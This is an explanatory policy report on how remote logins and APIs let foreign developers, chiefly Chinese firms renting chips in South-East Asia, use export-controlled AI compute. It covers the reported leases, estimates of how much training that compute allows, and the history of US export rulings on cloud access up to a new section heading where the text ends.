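# Remote logins and APIs as access to controlled AI functions

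## What a remote login or an API gives its user

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical information may leave the country and who may receive them. Since 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's supply of the most powerful AI chips. The rules mainly cover things that move, such as chips or technical drawings, but a cloud company's customer can use a chip without moving it. The customer signs in over the internet, and a machine in another country does the work and sends back the result. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, judges remote access more than sufficient for training frontier models (the most capable models of their day), for intelligence analysis and for most commercial needs. Tan's exceptions are uses such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, which still require possession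 of the chip.

What people call cloud access varies widely in how much it gives the customer. One kind of login lets the customer use a thousand chips for any purpose, while another only lets a program send questions to a finished model.

### Compute, weights and what training produces

The main product of AI development is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine what a model does with its input. A computer combines the input with the weights in a fixed order to produce an output, such as the next word of a sentence or a label for an image. Training is the search for good weights. A program runs examples through the model, measures how far each output falls from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. Training uses compute, meaning processing power and the chips that supply it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expected a frontier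 training run of that year to use tens of thousands of specialised chips.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, usually much less than it was first trained on, to change what it does. Inference means running a trained model, with its weights fixed, to get outputs.

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 140-gigabyte file. It downloads in about nineteen minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, even if training it took weeks on thousands of chips.

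### One job through four interfaces

Suppose a company wants a language model to answer its engineers' questions about turbine repair. It cannot buy enough good chips in its own country, but a provider abroad has them.

The company might rent whole servers and work on them through an SSH session, an encrypted connection that lets a user type commands on a distant machine. An engineer installs software, copies the repair records to the servers, starts the training program, watches the error fall and copies the trained weights back. The company controls almost everything that runs on the hardware, including the choice of job. It can train a turbine model one day and something quite different the next without asking anyone. When the lease ends, it keeps the weights, the code and the experience its engineers gained.

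With a console login, the engineer signs in to the provider's web page or command tool and submits a job to a managed cluster, a group of linked machines that the provider runs. The job description says which program to run, where the data is and how many chips to use. The provider's software finds free machines, starts them and handles failures. The company gives up control of the operating system and avoids much tedious work, but it can still write its own training code and download the weights, so for this job the result is the same as with SSH. A legal definition can still cover only one of the two. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief on a bill before the US Congress, warns that the Senate text covers customers who rent bare machines ("infrastructure as a service") but not the same customers when they train on a managed platform ("platform as a service").

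An API endpoint gives narrower access than a remote login. It is a network address that accepts a request from a program, performs one defined function and returns the result. At a fine-tuning endpoint, the company uploads a few thousand repair questions with good answers, picks one of the provider's models and perhaps adjusts a few settings. The provider's code then trains the model. The company usually gets back a name by which it can call its tuned model, and the weights stay on the provider's disks unless the provider offers a download. Training APIs differ a good deal in whether they let users download the weights.

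The company cannot train a model through an endpoint that only answers queries, but it can come close to the same effect by placing examples in its requests. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sketches how a developer could build a chatbot this way that answers only mathematics questions, using GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI. The application would insert each user's question into a template that opens with sample questions and answers, including a polite refusal to discuss an election, in the hope that the model continues the pattern. This does not change the model's weights. The company in the turbine example could use the same method, and would keep only the answers it had saved.

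| Interface | What crosses the network | What the user controls | What the provider can see | What the user has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH session on a rented server | Commands, data and code out; text and weights back | Operating system, code, data, choice of job | Customer details, hours, power draw, chip activity; normally not code or data | Weights, code, logs, experience |
| Console login to a managed cluster | Job description, code and data out; logs and weights back | Code, data and choice of job, within the platform's limits | The same, plus the job description | Weights, code, logs, experience |
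| Fine-tuning API | Training examples out; name of a tuned model back | Examples, base model, a few settings | Examples, settings and later queries | Own examples and saved outputs; weights only if the provider allows a download |
| Query-only API | Questions out; answers back | Wording and number of queries | Every question and answer, if it keeps records | Saved answers |

A provider sees more of what users do when it gives them less freedom. An API provider's software has to read a request to answer it, while the owner of a rented server mostly sees the job from the outside. According to Heim and colleagues' interviews with six commercial providers, companies often collect technical measurements, such as how busy the chips are and how much traffic passes between machines, to improve the service. By design, they typically cannot inspect the customer's code and data. Tan instead describes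 the limit as a matter of policy, writing that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor workloads, partly for privacy, but have the technical means to do so. A government could order a company to change its policy, but removing a limit built into the service would take engineering work.

A provider can often guess what a customer is running without looking inside the workload. A large training run keeps its chips working at a steady rate, exchanges data between them in recognisable patterns, and sends little traffic to the wider internet. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. They rightly caution that researchers had mostly run the sample jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than a commercial data centre offers, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator.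 A customer can also disguise the pattern, though this would probably slow the work down.

### Why the machine does not have to travel

None of these versions gives the company a chip, a manual for making one or the provider's internal software. The company does not need them, because a buyer wants a training chip for its arithmetic, and the results are equally good wherever the calculations are done.

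Shevlane similarly describes a model as both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and it performs tasks when run on a suitable computer. The owner can let others use some of the tool's functions without giving them the file. Shevlane compares this with laboratories that print DNA to order. The client receives the molecule but never touches the synthesiser, so the laboratory has to screen the order.

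Export law defines "technology" as the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. That definition fits drawings and know-how well but fits a remote login badly, and whether a login can count as an export at all is a separate legal dispute. Remote use also has practical limits. In Shevlane's example, a self-driving car cannot rely on always having a strong connection, so its software has to run on board.

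### Substantive access

A login sometimes gives its user as much as having the machine would, and sometimes very little. Kim (2026), in *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, writes that SSH connections, console logins and API calls that expose high-risk functions can all "amount to substantive access to compute". Kim imagines a South Korean engineer who repeatedly calls endpoints named /train, /fine-tune and /target-detection on a model in a US data centre. No technical document changes hands, yet the ability to perform military functions builds up in one place.

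Substantive access is the practical ability to make a controlled item perform a controlled function for one's own purpose and at a useful scale, whoever owns the item. The term is descriptive and has no settled legal meaning, and the closest US texts use other wording. Kim notes that, as of early 2026, neither US nor South Korean export law defined API-based access to computation as a category. The U.S. Congress came closest to the idea in a 2024 House bill, which stalled in the Senate. The bill defined remote access as reaching an item over a network "to use the functions of the item" where that use may pose a serious risk to national security. The rule now in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns access to "a significant volume of computing power".

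Kim leaves the threshold open, and the three endpoints in the example are less alike than their names suggest. Someone who calls /train makes a new model; someone who calls /target-detection uses a model that already exists. A shorter version of the paper, the Korea Economic Institute's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, frames the issue as who can use which compute, for how long and for what purpose. Five questions, slightly more detailed than that, do most of the sorting:

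- Which function does the interface expose? A rented server offers everything the chip can do. An endpoint may offer one thing, and the provider can shrink even that: Shevlane mentions a Google service whose facial recognition works only on a particular set of celebrities, which makes it a poor instrument of surveillance. A query endpoint for a general language model looks just as narrow from outside, but the model behind it can write code, translate or summarise intelligence reports.

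- How much of it can the user get? Tan discusses INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips through an Indonesian data centre. Tan reckons this enough to fine-tune frontier models and orders of magnitude short of what training a new one takes. The US rule of November 2026 answers the question with a number, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip power.

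- Who chooses the job? The renter of a server does. At a fine-tuning endpoint the provider has already settled the method and the list of base models. On a query endpoint it can also set terms of use: OpenAI sorted the uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, those it refused, such as spam, and those it judged case by case.

- For how long, or how often? Kim compares two organisations that each have 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One tests them for two days, which comes to 4,800 chip-hours. The other trains models on them almost daily for six months, or roughly 430,000 chip-hours, about ninety times as much.

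- What does the user keep afterwards? The answer ranges from a complete set of weights to a folder of saved replies.

Kim's comparison shows that the number of chips means little without the hours of use. It does not show that the six-month user would be building "strategic-level" capabilities by training "massive models", as Kim concludes. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. A hundred of them running at that rate for six months would perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a sixtieth of the 10^26 at which South Korea's AI Basic Act begins to treat a system as high-performance, according to the Korea Economic Institute. It is plenty for fine-tuning and for small models with a dangerous speciality, but far too little for a frontier model. Kim also concedes that compute is only one ingredient, alongside data, model design,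 engineering skill and organisational learning, so an unskilled user may gain very little capability from a long lease.

### What survives when the account closes

The question of what the user keeps deserves more attention than the others because the answer determines what a provider or government can still undo. Suppose the provider closes the turbine company's account. If the company trained its model through SSH or a console and downloaded the weights, its capability is retained and it can keep using the model. If it relied on a query endpoint, or on a tuned model that stayed with the provider, its capability was dependent and ended with its access.

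Because users depend on the provider for continued access, the provider can cut them off, whereas a government has no comparable way to disable a chip after its sale. Heim and colleagues rate closing accounts as highly feasible and note that providers do it widely. On similar grounds, Heim and Egan's 2023 comment to the US Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, recommended using the cloud as a point of control for its "greater flexibility and precision".

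The two kinds of capability are harder to separate than the turbine case suggests. Model weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, points out that consumer hardware is unlikely to support large models. A company that trained its model on rented chips may have to rent chips again to serve it to many users. Still, running a model usually takes much less hardware than training it, and the company can look for that hardware anywhere, including among older or domestic chips.

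Users who depend on a provider for access still keep the answers they receive. A customer can save a model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Each answer is worth little by itself, but a large, well-chosen collection can be used to train a model that no provider can switch off. Shevlane listed this threat in 2022 as model stealing and suggested query quotas as a check. For some uses, revoking access later doesn't help at all. Someone who asks a remote system to pick out vehicles in an image can act on the answer before anyone closes the account.

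### The API as safeguard and as leak

AI developers adopted the API partly as a safety measure. Shevlane named this practice structured access and gave it a theory. The developer offers controlled interaction with a model instead of releasing it, both to prevent harmful use and to stop users from escaping the restrictions by altering the model or building a copy. The developer can control use through the model itself, for instance by leaving a dangerous skill out of its training, or through procedures such as vetting customers, monitoring queries and limiting their number. Controls on modification and reproduction start with not giving out the weights. Users can still fine-tune the model remotely, with the developer vetting each proposed change.

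The argument for controlled access is that the alternative, publishing some parts of a system and withholding others, works badly. Shevlane argues that for dual-use software, partial publication can't prevent misuse while allowing legitimate use, because users know either too little to use the software at all or enough to use it for anything. When Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT, they withheld the last piece of code, which produced text, because they feared offensive replies. Users could get no replies from the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Published information also spreads beyond its first recipients, and nobody can withdraw it.

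Solaiman, writing at the AI company Hugging Face, placed the API on a longer scale, a gradient of release with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, API access, downloadable weights, and fully open with all components public. Openness makes outside research and audits easier but risks harder to control. Restricting access does not always keep a model's weights or design secret. Stability AI at first let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion only on a hosted service, but the weights leaked after twelve days. Queries can also reveal facts about a model's design, as when outsiders used a testing tool to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. For judging remote access, the scale is rather coarse where it matters most, because it puts query-only and fine-tuning APIs on one level. It also leaves out rented chips, because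 it covers only models.

Critics of structured access object that it lets a few companies decide who may use a powerful technology and for what. Shevlane replies that governments can regulate those decisions, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. Shevlane adds that open release lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and that those who gain most may be people who already have power. This is a fair answer to the idea that publishing a model spreads power by itself, but it is less reassuring about the period before regulation exists, when the company decides alone. Kim's worry about concentration is instead about the customer, who could accumulate capability through a provider's machines.

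Export control officials may see the same API as a leak. In a June 2026 letter, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export two of them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reads the letter as treating API access to a model as a "release" of controlled technology, contrary to the department's consistent earlier position on cloud software. IAPS finds it unclear whether the letter covers remote use that transfers no model weights.

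Shevlane compares an API with publishing the weights, and concludes that an API withholds a great deal. An export official compares it with giving a particular foreign user nothing, so any useful answer counts as a loss. The safeguards Shevlane describes also depend on the provider knowing who its users are. Tan lists ways around this, including shell companies that hide the real owner, private networks that mask a user's location, and large jobs split among several data centres.

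## Chinese developers renting AI chips in other countries

Tan's list includes shell companies, and a similar real case occurred in Malaysia, where a Chinese AI developer rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in early 2025. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes the case without naming the company. That March, four of the company's engineers flew in from Beijing with sixty hard drives holding 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. They used the data to train a model on the servers, and later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

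The company had first used the same data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. After Nvidia and its vendors began to check more strictly who was using the chips, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian firm instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune (2025).

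The engineers carried drives because they expected an internet transfer to take months. Sending 80 terabytes over a steady one-gigabit-per-second connection would take just over a week, so the connection available to them was probably much slower. The results were perhaps two hundred times smaller than the data, so a renter could easily have sent them home over the network.

Such rentals were generally lawful before the November 2026 rule because earlier US rules governed where chips went and who owned them, but did little to regulate who used them remotely.

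### A lease in Jakarta, link by link

The best-documented contract chain is that of INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up in Tan's example. The Wall Street Journal traced it in 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises the findings. Blackwell is the Nvidia chip generation that includes the B200, and each GB200 rack in the deal combines 72 Blackwell chips.

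| Link in the chain | Who or what | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Nvidia sells to Aivres, a server builder in California | Nvidia says it cleared its partners before shipment |
| Purchase of the servers | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, buys 32 racks (2,304 chips) for about $100 million | Wall Street Journal investigation |
| Data centre | Indosat's own site in Jakarta, with the servers in place by October 2025 | Wall Street Journal investigation |
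| Lease | INF Tech signs; Aivres had found it as a client before Indosat bought anything | Unnamed sources |
| Login | INF Tech's engineers, presumably from Shanghai | Inference from the lease |
| Data and weights | Data to Jakarta, finished weights back to INF Tech | Inference; no published account of the route |

Indosat, an Indonesian company, bought the racks once it had a Chinese tenant for them, so the tenant's demand determined the purchase. The seller, Aivres, may also be partly Chinese-owned. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent. Aivres does not disclose its ownership. The article also mistakenly says that the servers arrived in China, an understandable error since the tenant can use them remotely.

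INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health, says it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Lawyers told the Journal the deal was legal, and Indosat's chief executive said American and Chinese customers go through the same checks. These statements do not establish what the chips are running. INF Tech's founder heads Fudan University's AI institute, and representatives of the university reportedly joined the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed the deal.

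### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

Larger Chinese companies rent far more chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report from March of that year. Aolani Cloud would own and operate the 500 racks, worth around $2.5 billion, and Aivres would again supply them.

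Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* adds details that make Aolani look like a firm built around one tenant. Aolani dates from late 2023, has a Cayman Islands holding structure, and has leased servers with Nvidia's older H100 chips to ByteDance since February 2025. Its existing hardware was worth roughly $100 million, about 4% of the cost of the planned purchase, and it is unclear who was funding the rest. Nvidia did not object, saying the export rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries". The H100 lease had been running for a year by then, but the 36,000-chip cluster was still a plan, with initial payments reportedly made. ByteDance was also weighing its options for a possible further cluster of over 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

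The public evidence on Alibaba is thinner. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the groups training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres (the report appeared in the Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, 2025). The same people described a steady increase in offshore training after April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The report is good evidence that the practice was common, but it does not give chip counts or link any particular model to a particular site.

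Tencent's reported supplier is Datasection, a Japanese company, and most of what is known about the hardware comes from Datasection. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, lists 5,000 B200s and a cluster of 10,000 of the newer B300s in Sydney. Wccftech, quoting the Financial Times, reports that Datasection has contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with one large customer, which deals with it through a third party. Unnamed sources identify that customer as Tencent. Datasection's chief executive would refer only to a "major customer", according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news.

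### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought more Nvidia hardware than any of these rental companies, and nobody outside it has fully accounted for where the chips are. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and that its Malaysian subsidiary soon acquired nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. Bloomberg's later figures, repeated by the Thai news site Thairath Online, were $4.6 billion and about 136,000 chips. The Times found that Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely. *MegaSpeed*, an entry by Nanos, Nishball and Patel in a ranking of cloud providers, names Alibaba as the primary customer, though they could not get access to the service to test it.

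US officials suspect Megaspeed of something more serious than renting out chips. If it sent chips into China without a licence, it smuggled them. If it bought them on behalf of a Chinese company, the purchases could be unlawful even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Its business would have been ordinary renting only if it was independent and kept its chips outside China.

The evidence for smuggling is mainly a gap in the inventory. Crypto News Navigator, citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed imported far more hardware than was known to be running in its data centres. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Bloomberg found Nvidia's count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners to be 50,000 short, and that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia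 said in November 2025 that its checks had found everything in place. A month later it said it had since checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found there.

Nvidia's account of its dealings with Megaspeed is also hard to follow. The company now says that it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, except for parts and replacement components that the Commerce Department later allowed. But Malaysian trade records for November 2025 list at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, as Megaspeed imports. That same month, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. A third party could have supplied the chips, so the records do not prove that Nvidia broke its ban, but they suggest that the ban did little to stop Megaspeed from growing.

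Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in a December 2025 statement that inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia had found "no evidence" of illicit transfers. *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026) reproduces part of the statement. The most careful official account is *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). Singapore's police have been investigating since February 2025 whether companies including Megaspeed falsely declared where servers would end up. A year later, they found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence over those declarations, but they issued a stern warning for information that Huang knew to be inaccurate. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other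 people continues.

The US case began at the Commerce Department in late 2024 and later passed to the Justice Department. Holt (2026) reported in *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips* that in December 2026 the Justice Department charged an executive who had worked with Megaspeed with allegedly redirecting Nvidia chips to China. The allegation concerns moving hardware, and chips moved to China were not available for rent in Malaysia. Counting all of Megaspeed's purchases both as smuggled chips and as rented compute would count many of them twice.

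### What 2,000 chips can train in ninety days

Chip counts become easier to judge when converted into training runs. Suppose a developer rents 2,000 B200s for 90 days. Nvidia's specification gives the B200 about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. (Nvidia also advertises higher figures, but they assume lower precision or a shortcut that skips zeros.) Real training jobs spend much of their time moving data, so 40 per cent of the maximum is a reasonable assumption; Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, which gives:

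2,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as six times the number of weights it uses for each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. The estimates below for DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen apply this rule to figures their developers published. Meta published its own total for Llama. The research group Epoch AI estimated the totals for GPT-4 and Grok 4, whose developers kept the details secret, and these two are much less certain.

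| Model | Developer and year | Training operations | Time on 2,000 B200s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, China, 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 19 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China, 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 21 days |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba, China, 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 50 days |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, US, 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | about 4 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8 months |
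| Grok 4 | xAI, US, 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | nearly 9 years |

So a medium-sized rental was enough for the final training run of a leading Chinese model of 2024 or 2025, but far too small for the largest American run in the table. Tan's judgement that INF Tech's chips fall orders of magnitude short of a frontier run needs some qualification. At the same speed and utilisation, INF Tech's 2,304 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, roughly a thirtieth of Grok 4's total but nearly five times DeepSeek-V3's. ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 over the same period, half of Grok 4's total.

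These comparisons probably overstate what a renter could do. All six models are more than a year old, and the leading models of late 2026 have very likely used more compute. The totals for the Chinese models also leave out failed runs, small experiments and most of the later training that teaches a model to reason or use tools. A developer with only enough compute for the final run would have to guess the right design on the first try. In the renter's favor, training in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, can nearly double the speed.

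### Renting compared with owning

For a single training run, renting a chip can be better than owning it, since the renter avoids most of the cost. People who call the rentals a loophole often assume that renting is as good as owning.

Datasection's figures allow a rough check. It agreed to buy 5,000 B200s for $272 million, or about $54,000 per chip including its share of the server, and had a three-year contract worth $406 million to support the purchase, according to MEXC. If that contract covers all 5,000 chips around the clock, the customer pays about $3.10 per chip-hour. At that rate, the 90-day run above would cost around $13 million, while buying the hardware would cost $109 million. A short lease would probably cost more per hour than a three-year commitment, but the rate would have to be eight times as high to match the purchase price.

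Over the full three years, buying is the better deal. A renter pays 50% more than the price of the hardware and owns nothing at the end. A buyer would also have to pay for a building, staff and electricity (perhaps $30 million for electricity alone for a cluster of this size), but would then own 5,000 ageing chips that are still useful. A Chinese developer cannot legally buy the chips at the ordinary price, so it may find the premium acceptable.

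The developer also has to trust the chips' operator with its data. The operator physically controls the machines, even when the service is designed to keep it from inspecting code and data. Recent Nvidia chips can encrypt data in use, which reduces this risk without removing it. Chinese law also limits the transfer of personal data abroad, so some training has to be done in China. Distance makes the work harder as well. The engineers in the Malaysian case spent more than eight weeks preparing their data and program because they knew that major changes would be difficult once the data had left China.

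The clearest difference in risk between renting and owning chips is that a renter can be cut off. Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant, and any customers on those servers would have had to move. Training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights so far, so a renter that downloads its checkpoints can resume on another cluster. It still loses time, possibly a lot if every other landlord faces the same new rule. ByteDance seems to have taken the danger seriously. *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia* (Liu, 2025) reports that ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025, partly because it feared that Washington might suddenly stop the supply.

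After the run, the developer can use the downloaded weights on whatever chips it has in China. Those now include some good ones. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in the summer of 2026. An H200 trains models at a bit less than half the speed of a B200, so ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would have about eight times the computing power of its H200 delivery. This helps explain why a company that can buy chips would still want to rent them.

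Once a developer has trained a model on rented chips and downloaded it, the model is as useful to the developer as if it had owned the chips. Renting is less useful for developing the next model, because research takes months of continuous experiments, which the chips' owner or a government can interrupt. A rule against remote access can therefore slow the development of later models, but it cannot take back models that developers have already downloaded.

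### How much compute Chinese developers rent abroad

No official count shows how much of Chinese developers' compute is in rented foreign data centres, and the contracts are private. The reported deals give only a rough minimum. INF Tech's chips and most of Datasection's come to around 17,000. Adding ByteDance's planned and possible clusters brings the total to some 60,000, and adding every chip in Bloomberg's count for Megaspeed brings it to nearly 200,000. The last figure is surely too high for these companies, since it assumes that all of Megaspeed's chips stayed abroad and served Chinese customers. Unreported leases, such as the one in the suitcase case, would add to the total.

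The share of Chinese developers' chips that are rented abroad also depends on how many chips they have at home, which is just as uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced US chips into China in 2025, a range that Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) quotes from CNN. Rentals would make up about 1 per cent of the combined total if 17,000 chips were rented and 1.6 million smuggled, and about 40 per cent if 200,000 were rented and 290,000 smuggled. Both figures count old and new chips equally and leave out Chinese-made chips and lawful imports, which would lower the share considerably if included. A fair guess seems to be between a few per cent and a fifth, with little confidence in either end.

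The short seller Culper Research claimed in May 2026 that Chinese users still accounted for about 20 per cent of Nvidia's chip sales through illegal diversion and South-East Asian intermediaries, according to the same CNN report. Culper profits if Nvidia's share price falls. Its figure measures a share of Nvidia's sales, not of Chinese compute, and appears to combine smuggled chips with chips that stayed abroad.

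Electricity gives a looser check on the claims. Huang and Lin cite an estimate of nearly 2,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in mid-2025. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so ByteDance's 500 racks would need about 60 megawatts before cooling, or 3 per cent of that capacity. The region could have housed several such clusters even then, alongside its Western customers, and its capacity has grown since. Caixin Global (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. For a single developer, the rented share may be much larger than the national average. A start-up such as INF Tech, with 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, could easily do most of its training there.

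## Is a login an export? From the 2009 US opinion to the Remote Access Security Act

Lawyers could call INF Tech's lease in Jakarta legal because, under the rules of the time, nobody exported anything when the company's engineers logged in. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency behind the November 2026 rule, had taken that position in January 2009, in response to a company's question about renting out computing power. This was more than a decade before the United States restricted AI chips. The answer follows fairly directly from how US regulations define an export.

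### Export, release and technology

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to "items", meaning physical goods, software and technology, but not services. Exporting an item means shipping or transmitting it out of the United States in any manner, so shipping a chip abroad and emailing a drawing abroad are both exports. Sending an item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing who uses it, or for what, within one foreign country is an in-country transfer.

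Technology includes information on how to install, maintain or repair an item as well as how to make it. People "release" technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) when they describe it to a foreign person in speech or writing, or let them inspect something that reveals it. A foreign visitor to a chip factory might learn controlled information by reading the settings off a machine's screen, but not by walking past the sealed machine.

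A release can happen entirely inside the United States. If a chip designer in California shows controlled drawings to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the EAR treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The employer needs a licence whenever sending the drawings to the colleague's home country would require one, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Home country means the country of most recent citizenship or permanent residence.

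The deemed-export rule applies when controlled technology or source code is revealed to the colleague. The colleague could run a simulation on a powerful computer down the hall without triggering the rule, provided the work revealed neither. An engineer who logs in from Shanghai is using the computer in much the same way, but from farther away.

### The opinion of January 2009

The company that wrote to BIS (2009) described customers who stored data on shared machines or ran "pre-determined programs" on their own data over the internet, and said the provider could not see which application a customer was running. BIS replied that the EAR do not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

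A modern training job illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a Chinese developer sends a dataset and a training program to a rented server in Ohio and receives a file of weights. The chips stay in Ohio, the provider's software stays on its machines, and the training program already belonged to the developer. The developer learns nothing about how to design or make the chips, and public manuals explain how to use them. BIS noted that the EAR would apply to any controlled software, or unpublished instructions for using the service, that the provider sent to the customer.

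The weights do cross the border, though. BIS dealt with such transfers under the heading of "derivative data". It reasoned that the user gets the main benefit from sending results abroad, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the user's agent. But BIS also wrote that a foreign user cannot be the exporter, because the EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States. Under the opinion, data can therefore be exported with nobody responsible for the export. This hardly matters as long as the results are uncontrolled, as most are.

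A result is controlled because of its content, regardless of the power of the chip that computed it. If a customer used a rented server to work out the shape of a missile part, the answer could be controlled technology even if a laptop could have produced it. The weights of a model that answers questions about turbines would not become controlled merely because they were computed on a chip that the customer could not buy. Under President Biden, the US government did create a control category for the weights of certain closed models, but IAPS notes that the category has gone unenforced since the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

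BIS had regulated remote use before. Licence Exception APP, which let companies ship certain computers abroad without individual licences, barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using those machines, whether in person or "computationally". In the 2009 opinion, BIS kept this condition for individual systems but decided that it did not apply to clouds where nobody could tell which machine a user was using.

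So the EAR could restrict remote use as a condition on shipped hardware, without calling the use an export. The practical reason for sparing cloud providers also does not fit the large leases of the 2020s, because an operator that buys 32 racks for a single tenant knows whose job is running on them.

### Hosted software

BIS extended the reasoning twice, first in a letter on cloud computing and deemed exports, which its list of *Advisory Opinions* dates to 11 January 2011. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS concluded that a cloud provider needs no deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can reach customers' controlled data, because the provider does not export that data. Another law firm, Nixon Peabody, complained in *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) that the 2009 and 2011 letters covered few situations and left the burden of compliance on users.

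The third letter, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with online shops whose customers run a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. BIS found no export of software. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, but the program stays on the server. BIS also said there "may be export of technology in this context", which is consistent with the missile example.

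In the same 2014 letter, BIS decided that certain foreign governments could use some encryption software on a US server without a licence, even though they could not receive a copy without one. It reasoned that nothing had left the country. Latham & Watkins credit the letter with letting hosted software grow quickly, because sellers did not have to treat each customer session as a possible export.

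All three opinions depend on the facts the companies described, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. Writing custom training code for 2,000 chips differs from running a pre-determined program, but the reason BIS gave, that nothing goes to the user, applies equally to both.

### Where the EAR did reach cloud users and providers

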